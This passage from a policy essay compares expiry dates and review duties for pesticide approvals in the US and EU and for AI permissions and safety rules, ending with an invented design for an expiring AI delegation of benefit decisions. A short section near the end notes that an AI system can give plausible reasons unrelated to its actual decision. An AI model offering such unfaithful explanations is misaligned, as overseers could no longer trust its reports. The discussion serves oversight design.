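Only 151 of the 582 decisions were final. The other 431 were interim decisions, which can impose new restrictions while leaving part of the legal work undone. Most of that work concerns endangered species. Before it can finish a review, the EPA must assess the risk to protected plants and animals and, where necessary, consult two wildlife agencies. The EPA says the whole process usually takes at least four years for each ingredient and sometimes more than 12, which is most of the 15-year review cycle.

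The EPA blamed the missed deadline on scientific complexity, the pandemic, lawsuits and late data from manufacturers. Products without a finished review stayed on the market. Congress then moved the deadline to 1 October 2026 in the 2023 budget (EPA, 2023).

The extra four years seem to have produced few final decisions. *Opposition Grows to Farm Bill Provision That Postpones Overdue Pesticide Safety Reviews* (Center for Biological Diversity, April 2026) reported final decisions in roughly 150 of the 726 cases, almost exactly the EPA's figure from 2022. The Center campaigns for stricter pesticide rules, and its round number may repeat the old one. If it was close, though, the EPA would have had to finish about 110 cases a month to meet the new deadline, after averaging about ten a year over the first 15 years.

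According to the Center, most of the finished cases were antimicrobials or products with low use and low toxicity. One late example is 4-CPA, which growers use to restrict root growth in sprouting mung beans. The EPA published its final decision on 4-CPA on 28 September 2026, three days before the deadline. The agency found no risks from it (Aidala, *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision*, 2026). Glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, was still under review. In 2022 the EPA had told a court that it could not decide on glyphosate until 2026 (AgWeb, *EPA Won't Meet Glyphosate Deadline*). In late August 2026 the agency was asking for comments on a literature search for a health assessment it had not yet written (EPA, *Agriculture News and Alerts*, 2026).

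A deadline that treats all 726 cases alike gives an agency no reason to start with the pesticides that could do the most damage. It makes sense to finish simple cases quickly, but the agency can also postpone the most difficult reviews more easily than the rest.

### Another five years?

On 30 April 2026, the House of Representatives voted 224 to 200 for a farm bill that would have moved the deadline again, to 2031. *Chemical Collision* (Coppess, 2026) explains that members first removed two other pesticide provisions, one shielding manufacturers from lawsuits and one stopping towns from restricting pesticides. The extension was in a separate section and attracted much less attention. A Senate draft in June also moved the deadline, and CropLife America (2026), which represents pesticide manufacturers, welcomed the extra time for thorough, science-based reviews.

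Thirty environmental and farming groups opposed an unconditional extension in a joint letter, the Center for Biological Diversity's *Oppose Farm Bill Section 10204's 5-year Extension of Pesticide Registration Review Deadlines* (2026). They accepted that most cases would need more time but predicted that manufacturers would ask for another five years in every future farm bill. They wanted Congress to extend the deadline one year at a time, and only if the EPA reviewed at least 100 ingredients a year, starting with those that other countries had banned. If the agency or Congress missed a target, every deadline would return to 2026.

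Yearly targets would reveal delays sooner than one date five years away, and the order of work would correct the bias towards easy cases. The penalty is fairly weak. Returning to a deadline that has passed would give campaigners a stronger basis for suing the EPA, but every product would stay on sale in the meantime. The target is also modest, because the 726 cases cover more than 1,100 ingredients, and reviewing 100 ingredients a year would take about 11 years.

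The Senate committee suspended work on its bill on 6 August without advancing it, as CropLife America complained, and the deadline passed with no farm bill in force. Leaders of the two agriculture committees released an agreed text on 6 December. According to *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* (Cameron, 2026), Congress had until 11 December to pass it as part of a spending package. Any extension passed with it would come more than two months after the missed deadline.

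### Approvals that expire in Europe

In the EU, by contrast, approvals expire unless renewed. Under a 2009 regulation, the EU approves the active substances in pesticides, and national governments authorise the products that contain them. A first approval lasts up to ten years. A renewal can last up to 15, or seven for substances that the EU hopes to replace with safer ones. The manufacturer must apply for renewal three years before expiry and supply up-to-date evidence. National experts and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assess the evidence, and the European Commission then proposes a decision to the member states. If an approval ends, a short transition clause lets governments allow up to six months for selling existing stocks and another year for using them.

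An earlier European programme shows how much this default matters. In 1993 the EU began re-examining about 1,000 substances that were already on the market. By 2009 about 250 had passed and about 70 had failed. Nearly all the rest, around two-thirds of the total, were removed because no company submitted complete evidence or the company withdrew. Some of these substances may have been dangerous, while others may have been harmless but not profitable enough to justify new studies. Regulators never had to find out which, so the programme removed many substances at little public cost, but it is not known how many useful ones were lost.

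The Commission can also reopen an approval at any time if new scientific knowledge suggests that a substance no longer meets the standard. It used this power in 2013 against three neonicotinoids, insecticides that can harm bees. After EFSA identified risks, the EU banned many of their uses on crops that attract bees, and in 2018 it extended the ban to all outdoor uses. The manufacturers later stopped seeking renewal, and the approvals lapsed. A trigger can therefore deal with a gradual harm when independent scientists are studying it, as many were with bees.

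Approvals can outlast their expiry dates, because the Commission has to extend an approval if the review runs late for reasons outside the manufacturer's control. The EU's first approval of glyphosate was due to end in 2012 but ran until late 2017, when the EU renewed it for five years. The EU extended it once more before renewing it for ten years in 2023. During an extension the product stays on sale under the old conditions, as it would in the United States. In February 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission may not grant extensions automatically and must check whether the manufacturer contributed to the delay.

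### Chlorpyrifos

Farmers used the insecticide chlorpyrifos on crops for decades. It kills insects by blocking an enzyme that nerves need, and regulators based their safety limits on how much a dose blocked that enzyme in animals or people. Evidence accumulated that smaller doses might affect the developing brain. A study that followed children in New York found that those with more exposure before birth scored lower on intelligence tests at age seven. No doctor could have spotted such an effect in a single child, and measuring the enzyme would not have revealed it either.

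The EU approved chlorpyrifos in 2006 for ten years and then extended the approval until January 2020. During the renewal review, experts re-examined an animal study that the manufacturer had commissioned in the 1990s. Independent scientists had obtained the data and argued in 2018 that the data showed changes in the brains of young rats, although the original report had found no such effect. In 2019 EFSA concluded that it could not set any safe level of exposure, because chlorpyrifos might affect the brain and damage DNA. The EU refused renewal in January 2020 and allowed about three months to use up stocks. Around the same time, it also refused to renew approval of the fungicides chlorothalonil and mancozeb and the insecticide thiacloprid.

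In the United States, two campaign groups petitioned the EPA in 2007 to end the use of chlorpyrifos on food. The agency proposed to do so in 2015, dropped the proposal under a new administration in 2017, and acted in 2021 because a court ordered it to. Another court overturned that decision in 2023. In December 2024 the EPA proposed to end the use on all but 11 food crops.

Expiry helped in Europe because the manufacturers needed a positive decision, so doubts about safety counted against them. In the United States, the same doubts could prolong the argument while farmers kept spraying. But the European review was late, since the original approval should have ended in 2016. It also depended on outsiders who asked for old data and reanalysed them. A renewal that relied on the company's summary of its own study might well have missed the problem.

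### The plan for unlimited approvals

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to give many substances approvals with no expiry date, as part of a package to simplify food safety law. The more hazardous substances that the EU already wants to replace would keep their expiry dates. The Commission would choose which of the others needed a targeted reassessment, and it could still reopen an approval at any time.

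The Commission argued that routine renewals occupy experts who could be studying riskier substances or assessing new, safer products. Manufacturers have long complained that renewals are slow, expensive and unpredictable. Environmental groups replied that a fixed renewal date is the only regular occasion when a company has to update its evidence, and that reassessment would come too late if officials had to notice a problem first. The plan needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law.

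The Commission has a reasonable point that examining every substance with equal care wastes effort if most of them are fine, and the long extensions show that the present system already schedules more reviews than it can complete on time. A competent selection process would probably have picked out chlorpyrifos, because the concerns about it were public well before 2019, so that case does not settle the argument. Substances that nobody has studied lately are harder cases. Without an expiry date, their manufacturers would have less reason to pay for new tests, and officials would have little reason to select them if no new tests were done. One compromise would be to keep a deadline for submitting new data on every substance but fully assess only those whose data raised doubts.

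### Burden of proof, data and staff

The European and American systems differ in more than their choice between expiry dates and a duty to review, so Europe's record does not by itself show that expiry dates protect the public better. The formal burden of proof is not the main difference, since American manufacturers must also justify their products. J. J. Keller's *General Provisions*, a reprint of federal rules, places the burden of persuasion "always on the proponent(s) of registration". In practice, though, the EPA must start and complete the process before that burden has any effect.

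Data requirements matter more. A European manufacturer loses its approval if it fails to apply with the necessary evidence, whereas an American one can delay a review that might restrict its product by sending its studies late. The EPA gave late data as one of its reasons for missing the 2022 deadline. Congress could change this without making registrations expire, for example by having a product suspended if its manufacturer does not supply data on time.

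Staffing also makes the American schedule harder to judge. According to the campaign groups' letter, the EPA's pesticide office shrank from about 900 full-time posts in 2005 to 520 in 2026, a fall of 42 per cent. The office also handles applications from companies and cannot control how many arrive. Slides by its director, Messina (2025), show that one backlog of overdue requests fell from 12,962 to 8,140 in the 2025 financial year. Companies quickly notice and complain when a decision on their application is late, but few people notice when the review of an old product is overdue. An expiry date would make manufacturers press for those reviews too, but with 520 people the office might respond by extending approvals or examining each product less carefully.

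## Where AI permissions and safety rules already carry dates

Governments and companies already set dates for some permissions to use AI, and some rules that restrain it, to expire or be reviewed. As with other powers and safeguards, a lapsed permission restricts the people who use AI, while a lapsed rule frees them.

| Measure | Permission or rule? | If nobody acts by the date |
|---|---|---|
| French trial of video analysis | Permission for police and transport operators | The permission ends |
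| EU exemption for scanning messages | Permission for companies | The permission ends |
| US guidance on high-impact AI in government | Rule, with waivers that work as permissions | The rule continues |
| EU AI Act | Rule | The rule continues |
| Utah's AI Policy Act | Both | Both end |
| AI developers' safety frameworks | Rules that companies set for themselves | The rules continue until the company changes them |

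### Cameras at the Paris Olympics

In May 2023 France passed a law for the 2024 Olympics that let police forces, transport operators and towns run software on live camera images at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. The software looked for predefined situations, such as a person entering a closed area, a dense crowd or an abandoned bag, and alerted a human operator. It could not use facial recognition. The permission was experimental and ended on 31 March 2025, and the government had to give Parliament an evaluation three months before that date.

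An independent chairman led the evaluation committee, but its members included the heads of the police and transport bodies that used the software, along with four legislators and several outside experts. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (January 2025) shows that the software raised many alerts but led to very few interventions. The table gives the results for RATP, the Paris public transport operator, during the Olympics.

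| Type of alert | Correct | False | Useful in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a closed area | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| Dense crowd | 305 | 41 | 1 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 2 |

Only 14 of these 2,085 alerts were useful. Correct alerts were often useless because staff were already there or the object was harmless. SNCF, the national railway, received 270 alerts about abandoned objects during the Games. Of these, 168 were false and another 81 concerned cleaning equipment.

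In Cannes, a different company's software raised 37,194 alarms during the film festival, and none of those that staff dealt with required sending an officer. At the Christmas market later that year, the software detected a weapon, and police sent to check found a blunt katana that someone had won at a fairground stall.

The Olympics were a poor test because so many police officers were on duty that the software had little to add. One camera covered a side entrance that officers were already guarding. Three of the four users tested software from the same company, and the committee found it hard to count the incidents that the software missed. Results improved over the year because staff chose better cameras and adjusted the settings, not because the software learned from use. The committee therefore refused to draw a general conclusion about AI in video surveillance. It left politicians to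 decide whether to end the trial, extend it or make it permanent.

### Too little evidence to stop

Both houses of Parliament took the weak results as a reason to continue. A report by the Sénat, the upper house, found the results too limited and piecemeal to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and favoured an extension. The Assemblée nationale, the lower house, called it premature to judge the technology. Dumortier (2026) notes in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* that legislators and the committee agreed the software had not contributed significantly to security at the Games.

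The case for more testing was reasonable, since users were getting better results and ordinary events would be a fairer test, but the same argument would justify extending any trial that produced weak evidence. The law did not define what result would count as failure. The committee settled its own list of indicators, such as false alarms and interventions, on 25 July 2024, the day before the opening ceremony. If Parliament had set a minimum standard for each use in advance, it could have dropped some uses and kept others. For example, the software was very poor at detecting fires and people who had fallen, and in Cannes it mistook a pavement for a person on the ground.

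Legislators first tried to extend the trial through a bill on transport security. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) reports that the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, ruled in April 2025 that the extension was unrelated to that bill. The original permission had already expired. A law for the 2030 Winter Olympics later extended the trial to 31 December 2027. Its final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026), passed the upper house on 5 February 2026, more than ten months after the expiry date. According to the Sénat's record of the negotiations, the law also strengthened ethical support for the staff involved.

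Within months, the government asked for three more years in a bill on public order. In June, a lower-house committee deleted the extension by adopting *Amendement n° CL513* (K/Bidi and Faucillon, 2026). The government restored it on 2 July. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026) allowed the software "on an experimental basis and until 31 December 2030". It also covered political events such as summits, and added buildings and public places at particular risk, which the interior minister would list. The government argued that wider use would allow testing in more varied conditions, as a Senate inquiry had recommended. The amendment set no performance standard, and it also moved the date in the paragraph on evaluation from 2027 to 2030.

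RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Council upheld most of the resulting law on 14 August. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), a permit for one of the new sites can last up to three months and be renewed for as long as the threat persists. The group opposes the technology and sees the extensions as a strategy to expand its use in small steps. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had also warned that experiments can accustom people to surveillance. That concern is plausible because respondents in the Israeli survey experiments gave more support to a policy already in force.

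The first extension largely met the three conditions for a real review. Parliament had an outside evaluation and its own inquiries, and France had managed without the software for ten months. The second extension had much less new information behind it, because the government asked for it about 18 months before the permission was due to expire and before the next evaluation. Ending the trial was still possible, as the committee showed by voting to delete the extension.

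Laurent Nuñez, who had used the power as head of the Paris police, also had a large part in renewing it. He sat on the evaluation committee while he was police chief, and he was interior minister when the government proposed the second extension. Parliament still had to approve the extension, so the process was stricter than renewal by the minister alone.

### Scanning private messages

The EU's temporary permission to scan messages would expire on a set date unless legislators extended it. In December 2020, EU privacy rules began to cover online messaging services, which left companies without a clear legal basis for scanning private messages for images of child sexual abuse. Facebook stopped scanning in the EU, and reports of such material from the region fell by more than half within months. Regulation 2021/1232 then exempted companies from the relevant rules until August 2024, while legislators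 negotiated a permanent law. They did not finish in time, so they extended the exemption to 3 April 2026.

The exemption counts as a permission because the scanning becomes unlawful, or at least legally doubtful, if it lapses. Its supporters see it as protection for children, but because it expires, those who want scanning to continue have to argue for renewing it.

The regulation required companies to publish yearly figures, including how often their software was wrong. In December 2023 the European Commission reported that companies had supplied data in different forms and that it could not firmly conclude whether the scanning was proportionate. The EU extended the exemption a few months later anyway. It had little new information when it did so, since the report's main finding was that the data were inadequate.

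An accuracy figure alone can be misleading when illegal material is rare. If one image in a million is illegal, software that finds every such image but wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the rest would classify more than 99.99 per cent of images correctly, yet about ten of every 11 images it flagged would be innocent. Software that matches copies of known images usually makes far fewer mistakes than software that detects new ones. A useful review would therefore need separate figures for each method, showing how many items it flagged, how many of those a person had checked and how many were wrongly flagged.

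In December 2025 the Commission proposed to extend the exemption to April 2028, and the member states agreed without changes. Parliament voted 458 to 103 on 11 March 2026 for a shorter extension, to August 2027, that excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. Talks failed five days later. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed Parliament for insisting on changes. *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026), by the campaign group EDRi, blames the governments and the Commission for refusing any new safeguards.

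On 26 March Parliament rejected the Commission's version by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's account of the vote (2026), and the exemption lapsed on 4 April. Like the lapse of Section 702, this was mainly a bargaining failure, since most members had supported some form of extension two weeks earlier.

The proposal came back that summer under an urgent procedure, and opponents now needed 361 votes to reject it, an absolute majority of Parliament's 720 members. CyberInsider reports that 314 voted to reject it and 276 voted against rejection, so it went ahead, although 311 opponents had been enough to block the extension in March. Under the urgent procedure, abstaining or staying away had the same effect as supporting the proposal. An expiry date gives critics much less power when a renewal passes unless an absolute majority rejects it.

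The lapse still changed the outcome. In *The Chat Control 1.0 saga* (2026), published on 4 August, EDRi expected scanning to return soon but welcomed the new version's protection for encryption. Legislators had argued over the terms, and the lapse had shown that they could let the exemption end. The 2026 process therefore meets the conditions on deliberation and a live option. It does less well on evidence, because negotiations broke down over which messages companies could scan, and narrowing the scope does not show how accurate the scanning is.

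### Waivers in US government

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, is a standing rule that requires US federal agencies to keep reviewing their "high-impact" AI systems. These are systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. The impact assessment must include a plan for reassessment, and people must periodically review the system's performance.

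The memorandum gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place, and required them to stop using high-impact systems that did not comply. That deadline worked as an expiry date for old permissions because, at least on paper, an agency could not keep a noncompliant system in service by doing nothing.

The requirements have two main exceptions. Pilot projects are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency tracks them. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must explain the decision in writing and can revoke the waiver later.

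A fixed expiry date would suit a waiver better than it would suit the safety requirements themselves, because a waiver is a permission. The chief AI officer works for the agency that wants to use the system, so a renewal by the same officer would be easier to get than one that needed approval from the budget office or an inspector general. Either of those might ask why the agency still could not comply.

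### Article 112 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates others that pose a high risk, such as screening job applicants. Article 112, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on whether the act needs new high-risk categories or more transparency rules, and whether supervision works well. It must also report on the whole act by August 2029, then every four years.

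These are review clauses, so the safeguards remain if a report is late. That is usually the safer default for a rule that protects people, but officials can easily neglect a duty that carries no penalty, as the Section 610 reviews show. The yearly review covers only certain lists. If the rules on general-purpose models became outdated soon after a broad report, the next broad report might be almost four years away unless the Commission acted early.

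The first reports may also come too soon to judge some of the rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems, some of them until August 2028. A report due that month would have no evidence of the effects of rules that had just started. The Commission could record a baseline before the rules begin, such as how often applicants successfully challenge automated decisions, and measure the change in the next report.

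The act also lets the Commission amend some of its technical parts, including the list of high-risk uses, for five years from August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of this power by a set date, but the power renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the member states object at least three months before the period ends.

### Utah's double expiry date

Utah's AI Policy Act, passed in 2024, was due to expire in May 2025. It required businesses using generative AI to disclose this to customers who asked, and required some licensed professionals to disclose it without being asked. It also created an Office of AI Policy, which can agree to relax state rules for a company testing a new product. Each agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended once.

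The act therefore set the same expiry date for a permission and a safeguard. Letting it lapse would have ended both companies' route to temporary exemptions and customers' right to be told about AI use. In March 2025 the legislature moved the date to July 2027. It also narrowed the duty to disclose, requiring professionals to disclose AI use unprompted only in high-risk dealings, such as those involving medical or financial advice.

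Legislators changed more than the date when they renewed the act, though they had less than a year's experience of it. They could have made the disclosure duty permanent and let only the office's power to relax rules expire. The experiment would still have been temporary, but the disclosure duty that serves as its safeguard would not have depended on another vote.

### Should AI laws expire?

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that fast technical change makes expiry dates especially useful. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, he cites a US rule that makes lorry drivers put warning triangles behind a stopped vehicle. A driverless lorry might have to carry a person just to do this, although warning lights on the vehicle could replace the triangles. Frazier would prefer such laws to have sunset clauses or, where that is impossible, frequent and rigorous reviews.

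The triangle rule is an example of how technology can make a rule outdated. But if the whole rule expired, lorries with human drivers would no longer need triangles either. A scheduled review could add an exception for driverless lorries and leave the rest of the rule in force.

Frazier accepts that a sunset clause may help a law pass and then fail to end it, as Berman also argues. Companies may also struggle to plan if they do not know whether a law will last. He thinks legislators can solve these problems by setting clear criteria in advance and asking university researchers to evaluate the results. The French trial suggests that the criteria matter at least as much as the evaluators. It had independent experts and a detailed report, but no agreement on what result would end it.

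He also infers from the high rate of changes in the Obama-era reviews that legislators probably often get statutes wrong too. But agencies could choose to review rules they already meant to change, so the rate is weak evidence about the average rule and even weaker evidence about the average statute.

A larger difficulty is that most AI laws of the kind Frazier discusses are safeguards, so expiry would favour the companies they restrain. Fast change in AI probably raises the share of bad rules, which strengthens the case for expiry. But suppose losing a good safety rule did ten times as much harm as keeping a bad one. By the earlier formula for measures that nobody reconsiders, expiry would then be the better default only if more than 10 in 11 rules were bad. Expiry could easily be the better default for a paperwork requirement with little effect on safety.

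Frazier also proposes "sunrise clauses", which would stop a law from taking effect until the regulator could enforce it. He points to California's privacy agency, which fell behind on its deadlines for writing rules. Such a clause could prevent confused enforcement, but it would also give the law's opponents a reason to keep the regulator short of staff. That risk would be smaller if the government had to fund the agency by a set date or explain why it hadn't.

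### Developers' schedules

AI developers combine dates with thresholds in their own safety rules. The thresholds are usually based on what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, so a company can respond before any harm occurs. But someone has to test the model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold, and the timing of tests has varied.

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. One test was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The other was six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Because the comparison was with the last fully assessed model, the company could not avoid an assessment by making each step small. Two successive threefold increases, for example,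 would count as ninefold.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, relied more on scheduled reporting. Anthropic committed to publishing reports every three to six months on the risks from its models and the measures against them, with outside review in some circumstances. It also dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if it lacked the required safeguards, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Outsiders could therefore expect more regular information, but it was less clear what would follow from a bad report.

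OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved away from fixed intervals. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version instead ties assessments mainly to new model releases and to significant changes in models' capabilities or use. If a model reaches the "High" capability threshold, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it.

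Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions replaced those numbers with a looser commitment to regular testing but kept early-warning tests, which are meant to show that a model is approaching a critical capability.

Looser timing lets a company concentrate on the models that have changed most, and a schedule based on a fixed multiple of computing power may miss improvements that come from better tools. But if a company promises only to test "regularly", outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is late. A release-based schedule also gives less protection against gradual changes in how customers use an existing model, unless the company treats those changes as a reason to test again.

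None of these schedules makes a model's approval expire. An AI agent's login credentials can expire automatically after a few hours, but a model remains in use when its next risk report is late. The companies also set their own schedules, much as ministers could extend their own powers under the Coronavirus Act.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

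## Designing an expiring AI delegation

This section uses an invented case to work out what an expiring AI delegation needs. A benefits agency receives 200 housing support claims a day, or 50,000 in a year of 250 working days. Caseworkers each decide ten claims a day and refuse about 30 per cent of them. The agency wants an AI system to decide every claim for twelve months, without a caseworker checking each decision before it goes out.

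### What expires and who renews it

The expiry date should apply to the permission but not to the safeguards around it. The permission lets one named version of the AI system decide one kind of claim, up to 200 a day. If the agency wants the system to decide disability claims as well, it must ask for a new permission. Claimants' right to appeal to a person and the agency's duty to keep records and publish error rates do not expire.

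A board outside the claims department, whose members include an auditor and a representative of claimants, can renew the permission, narrow it or refuse to renew it. The head of the department should not be able to renew it, because the department's budget comes to depend on the permission. If the board does nothing, the permission lapses.

If the delegation lapses, the AI system stops taking new claims the next morning, and caseworkers take over any it has not decided. Its earlier decisions stand, though claimants can still appeal against them. The board may grant one 30-day extension, but only if it publishes what new information it expects in that time.

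| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Before the start | The agency records the fixed baseline |
| Months 4 and 8 | Caseworkers take over all claims for a week, as a rehearsal |
| Month 9 | The board receives the evidence and publishes it for comment |
| Month 11 | The board votes |
| End of month 12 | The permission lapses unless the board has renewed it |

### Evidence and the fixed baseline

Before the permission starts, the AI system and the caseworkers decide the same 3,000 claims, and only the caseworkers' decisions count. A senior officer settles the disagreements and rechecks some claims on which they agreed, since both can make the same mistake. The agency then records the error rates of both, the refusal rate, the waiting time, the share of appeals that succeed, and the number of employees who can decide a claim unaided.

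During the year, caseworkers decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the AI system's answer. By month nine they should have covered 3,000 claims. If the system started with an error rate of 2 per cent, two samples of this size would typically differ by about 0.4 percentage points by chance, so a rise of one point would stand out.

The system's own confidence in its decisions should carry little weight. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), a formal model of how much authority an organisation should give an AI system, likewise bases trust mainly on evidence that others have validated.

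The board should also decide at the start what result would count as failure, which the French Parliament did not do for its video trial. It could choose an error rate above 3 per cent, or one above the caseworkers' rate. If the system fails, the board can still renew the permission, but it has to publicly explain why.

### Fallback capacity

The board can refuse renewal only if people can take over the work. If a trained caseworker handles ten claims a day, 200 claims a day require 20 caseworkers working each day, or about 24 on the payroll to cover holidays and illness.

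Suppose only eight caseworkers are available when the board votes, because the others found new jobs and nobody replaced them. They could decide 80 claims a day, so the backlog would grow by 120 a day and reach 2,400 after 20 working days. If the agency needed 60 working days to hire and train 12 more people, 7,200 claimants would be waiting for help with their rent by then. Twenty caseworkers could keep up with new claims but not reduce the backlog. Four more would clear it in 180 working days.

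A board that saw these figures would renew the permission almost regardless of the evidence. It would be in the same position as legislators who regard a lapse as a disaster, even if nobody at the agency had planned it. Eight claims a day may even be too optimistic, since people who have not decided a claim for a year may manage only five.

The agency can track this risk by dividing the number of claims its trained staff could decide in a day by the number that arrive. With eight caseworkers the ratio is 80/200, or 40 per cent. Because the ratio is easy to measure, the agency should check it more often than once a year. It should start hiring or training staff as soon as the ratio falls below 100 per cent.

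### Keeping refusal possible

If each caseworker costs £40,000 a year, keeping all 24 in their old jobs would cost £960,000 and cancel the saving. The agency could instead keep them as a reserve, moving them to other work and having each spend one day in ten on claims, at a cost of £96,000 a year. Together they would decide about 5,000 claims a year, enough to supply the sample for the review. But if the delegation lapsed, they would be pulled away from their new jobs, and the agency would have to train a replacement whenever one left the reserve.

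A partial lapse needs fewer people. The AI system could keep its authority to approve claims but lose its authority to refuse them. It would then pass on about 60 claims a day, which eight caseworkers could handle. But if they received only claims that the system would have refused, they would know its decision and might follow it. The agency could use their spare capacity to mix in 20 claims that the system would have approved. The main drawback is that nobody would catch most wrong approvals, and some claimants might later have to repay money they had spent. A partial lapse also needs its own end date, or it could easily become permanent.

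Rehearsals show whether caseworkers could take over if the delegation lapsed. Twice a year, the agency turns the AI system off for a week and caseworkers decide every claim. Each rehearsal takes 100 days of caseworkers' time, which costs about £19,000. It may reveal that passwords have expired or that the guidance describes last year's rules. If only eight caseworkers turned up, 600 claims would be left undecided at the end of the week. That would be unpleasant for the claimants, but far less so than if the agency discovered the shortage only after a lapse.

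A transition clause would help only if hiring began on the first day and the AI system's share of claims decreased on a fixed schedule.

### Updates during the year

The supplier may replace the model several times before the permission expires, so the agency should run every new version on the 3,000 baseline claims before letting it decide real ones. The supplier must never see those claims, or it could tune the model to them. Changes to the system's instructions or data sources can also alter its decisions, so the agency should test them the same way.

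Each new version needs to be compared with the version the board approved, not with the one before it, because small changes can add up. If each of six updates changes the result in 1 per cent of the baseline claims, or 30 decisions, up to 180 decisions could end up different from those of the approved version. The board might allow a total change of 2 per cent and require its approval for anything more.

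The agency should count changed decisions as well as errors. A new version could correct all 60 of the original errors and make 60 new ones, leaving the error rate at 2 per cent while different people lost their benefits. The baseline claims will also go out of date as rents and rules change, so the agency should add recent ones and report the results for the two sets separately.

Suppliers sometimes withdraw old models, which could force the agency to choose between using an untested version and letting the delegation lapse immediately. The agency's contract should require the supplier to keep the approved version available until the board has ruled on the new one.

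### When twelve months is too long

AI capabilities can change greatly within months, which can make a permission outdated even if the agency's own system stays the same. For example, claimants may start using AI to write their applications, or a rival system may make half as many errors. Faster change requires more frequent reviews under the interval formula.

But shorter terms can weaken the evidence. If the agency held a full review every three months and spread the same checking effort across those reviews, each would cover only 750 claims. Chance would then typically shift the comparison with the baseline by about 0.6 points, more than half of the one-point rise the board wants to detect.

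A better arrangement would keep the yearly vote and add a short quarterly report on changes in the model, the claims and the available alternatives. The agency would examine each quarter's sample separately and also combine it with the earlier ones. The board could bring the expiry date forward if a report worried it, but it could not postpone the date without a proper renewal.

### Letting AI prepare the renewal

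Staff must condense thousands of decisions and complaints into a report for the board, and when they are busy they will be tempted to give the job to an AI system. If they use the model under review, or a closely related one, the report may miss errors in the reviewed model's decisions.

A ban would be hard to enforce. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied reviewers for ICML, a large machine learning conference. The organisers banned some reviewers from using language models and let others use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model, and 36.5 per cent of those allowed limited use reported at least one forbidden use. Reviewers who broke the rules often blamed their workload or uncertainty about the limits.

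A randomised comparison of the two policies found almost no difference in acceptance rates, which were 27.0 and 26.5 per cent. So many people broke the rules that the two groups behaved more alike than the organisers intended, so the result does not show that AI assistance is harmless. The reviews also did not decide whether an AI system kept its authority. Relying on people alone has risks too. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the organisers had inserted, while the language model GPT-4 could find some such flaws.

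Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to administrative law for rules on using AI in governance. Legislatures and courts already supervise agencies that know more than they do and may pursue different aims. Caputo draws five lessons from this:

- Overseers can balance an agency's freedom to use its expertise against the risk that it will misuse that freedom.
- They should delegate for limited purposes, with a clear guiding principle, and may keep some questions for themselves.
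- They can demand reasons and a proper process even when they cannot judge the substance of a decision.
- Public participation brings in local knowledge and makes decisions more legitimate.
- Relying on someone else's greater expertise is sometimes the right choice.

Caputo's examples are about governing AI, such as setting the threshold at which a company must run a full safety evaluation. An AI system could research and propose the threshold, while an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. The framework therefore fits preparing a renewal better than handling benefit claims.

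In the agency's case, AI could search complaints for patterns and draft tables. People would set the failure standard, make sure the sample was random, decide the sampled claims before seeing any AI answer, and write the recommendation. Claimants and caseworkers would have a month to comment on the evidence.

The demand for reasons is harder to meet. Courts expect an agency to give its true reasons, not a justification it made up later, but an AI system can produce a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its decision. Caputo hopes that studying how models work and monitoring their written reasoning could eventually reveal more than overseers learn from human agencies. Those methods are still imperfect, so reviewers should also test the explanations. If the stated reason for refusing a claim is that the applicant's income was too high, reviewers can lower the income in a copy of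 the claim and see whether the decision changes.

The agency might also want a second AI system to correct the first. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tested two models in two artificial settings and found that results varied widely and that an AI reviewer could spoil sound decisions as well as correct bad ones. Giving the reviewer an explicit list of possible actions stopped the damage for one model, but that model then failed to make some useful corrections. Until the agency has measured both effects on its own claims, a second system should only flag cases for a caseworker.

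### Keys that expire by themselves

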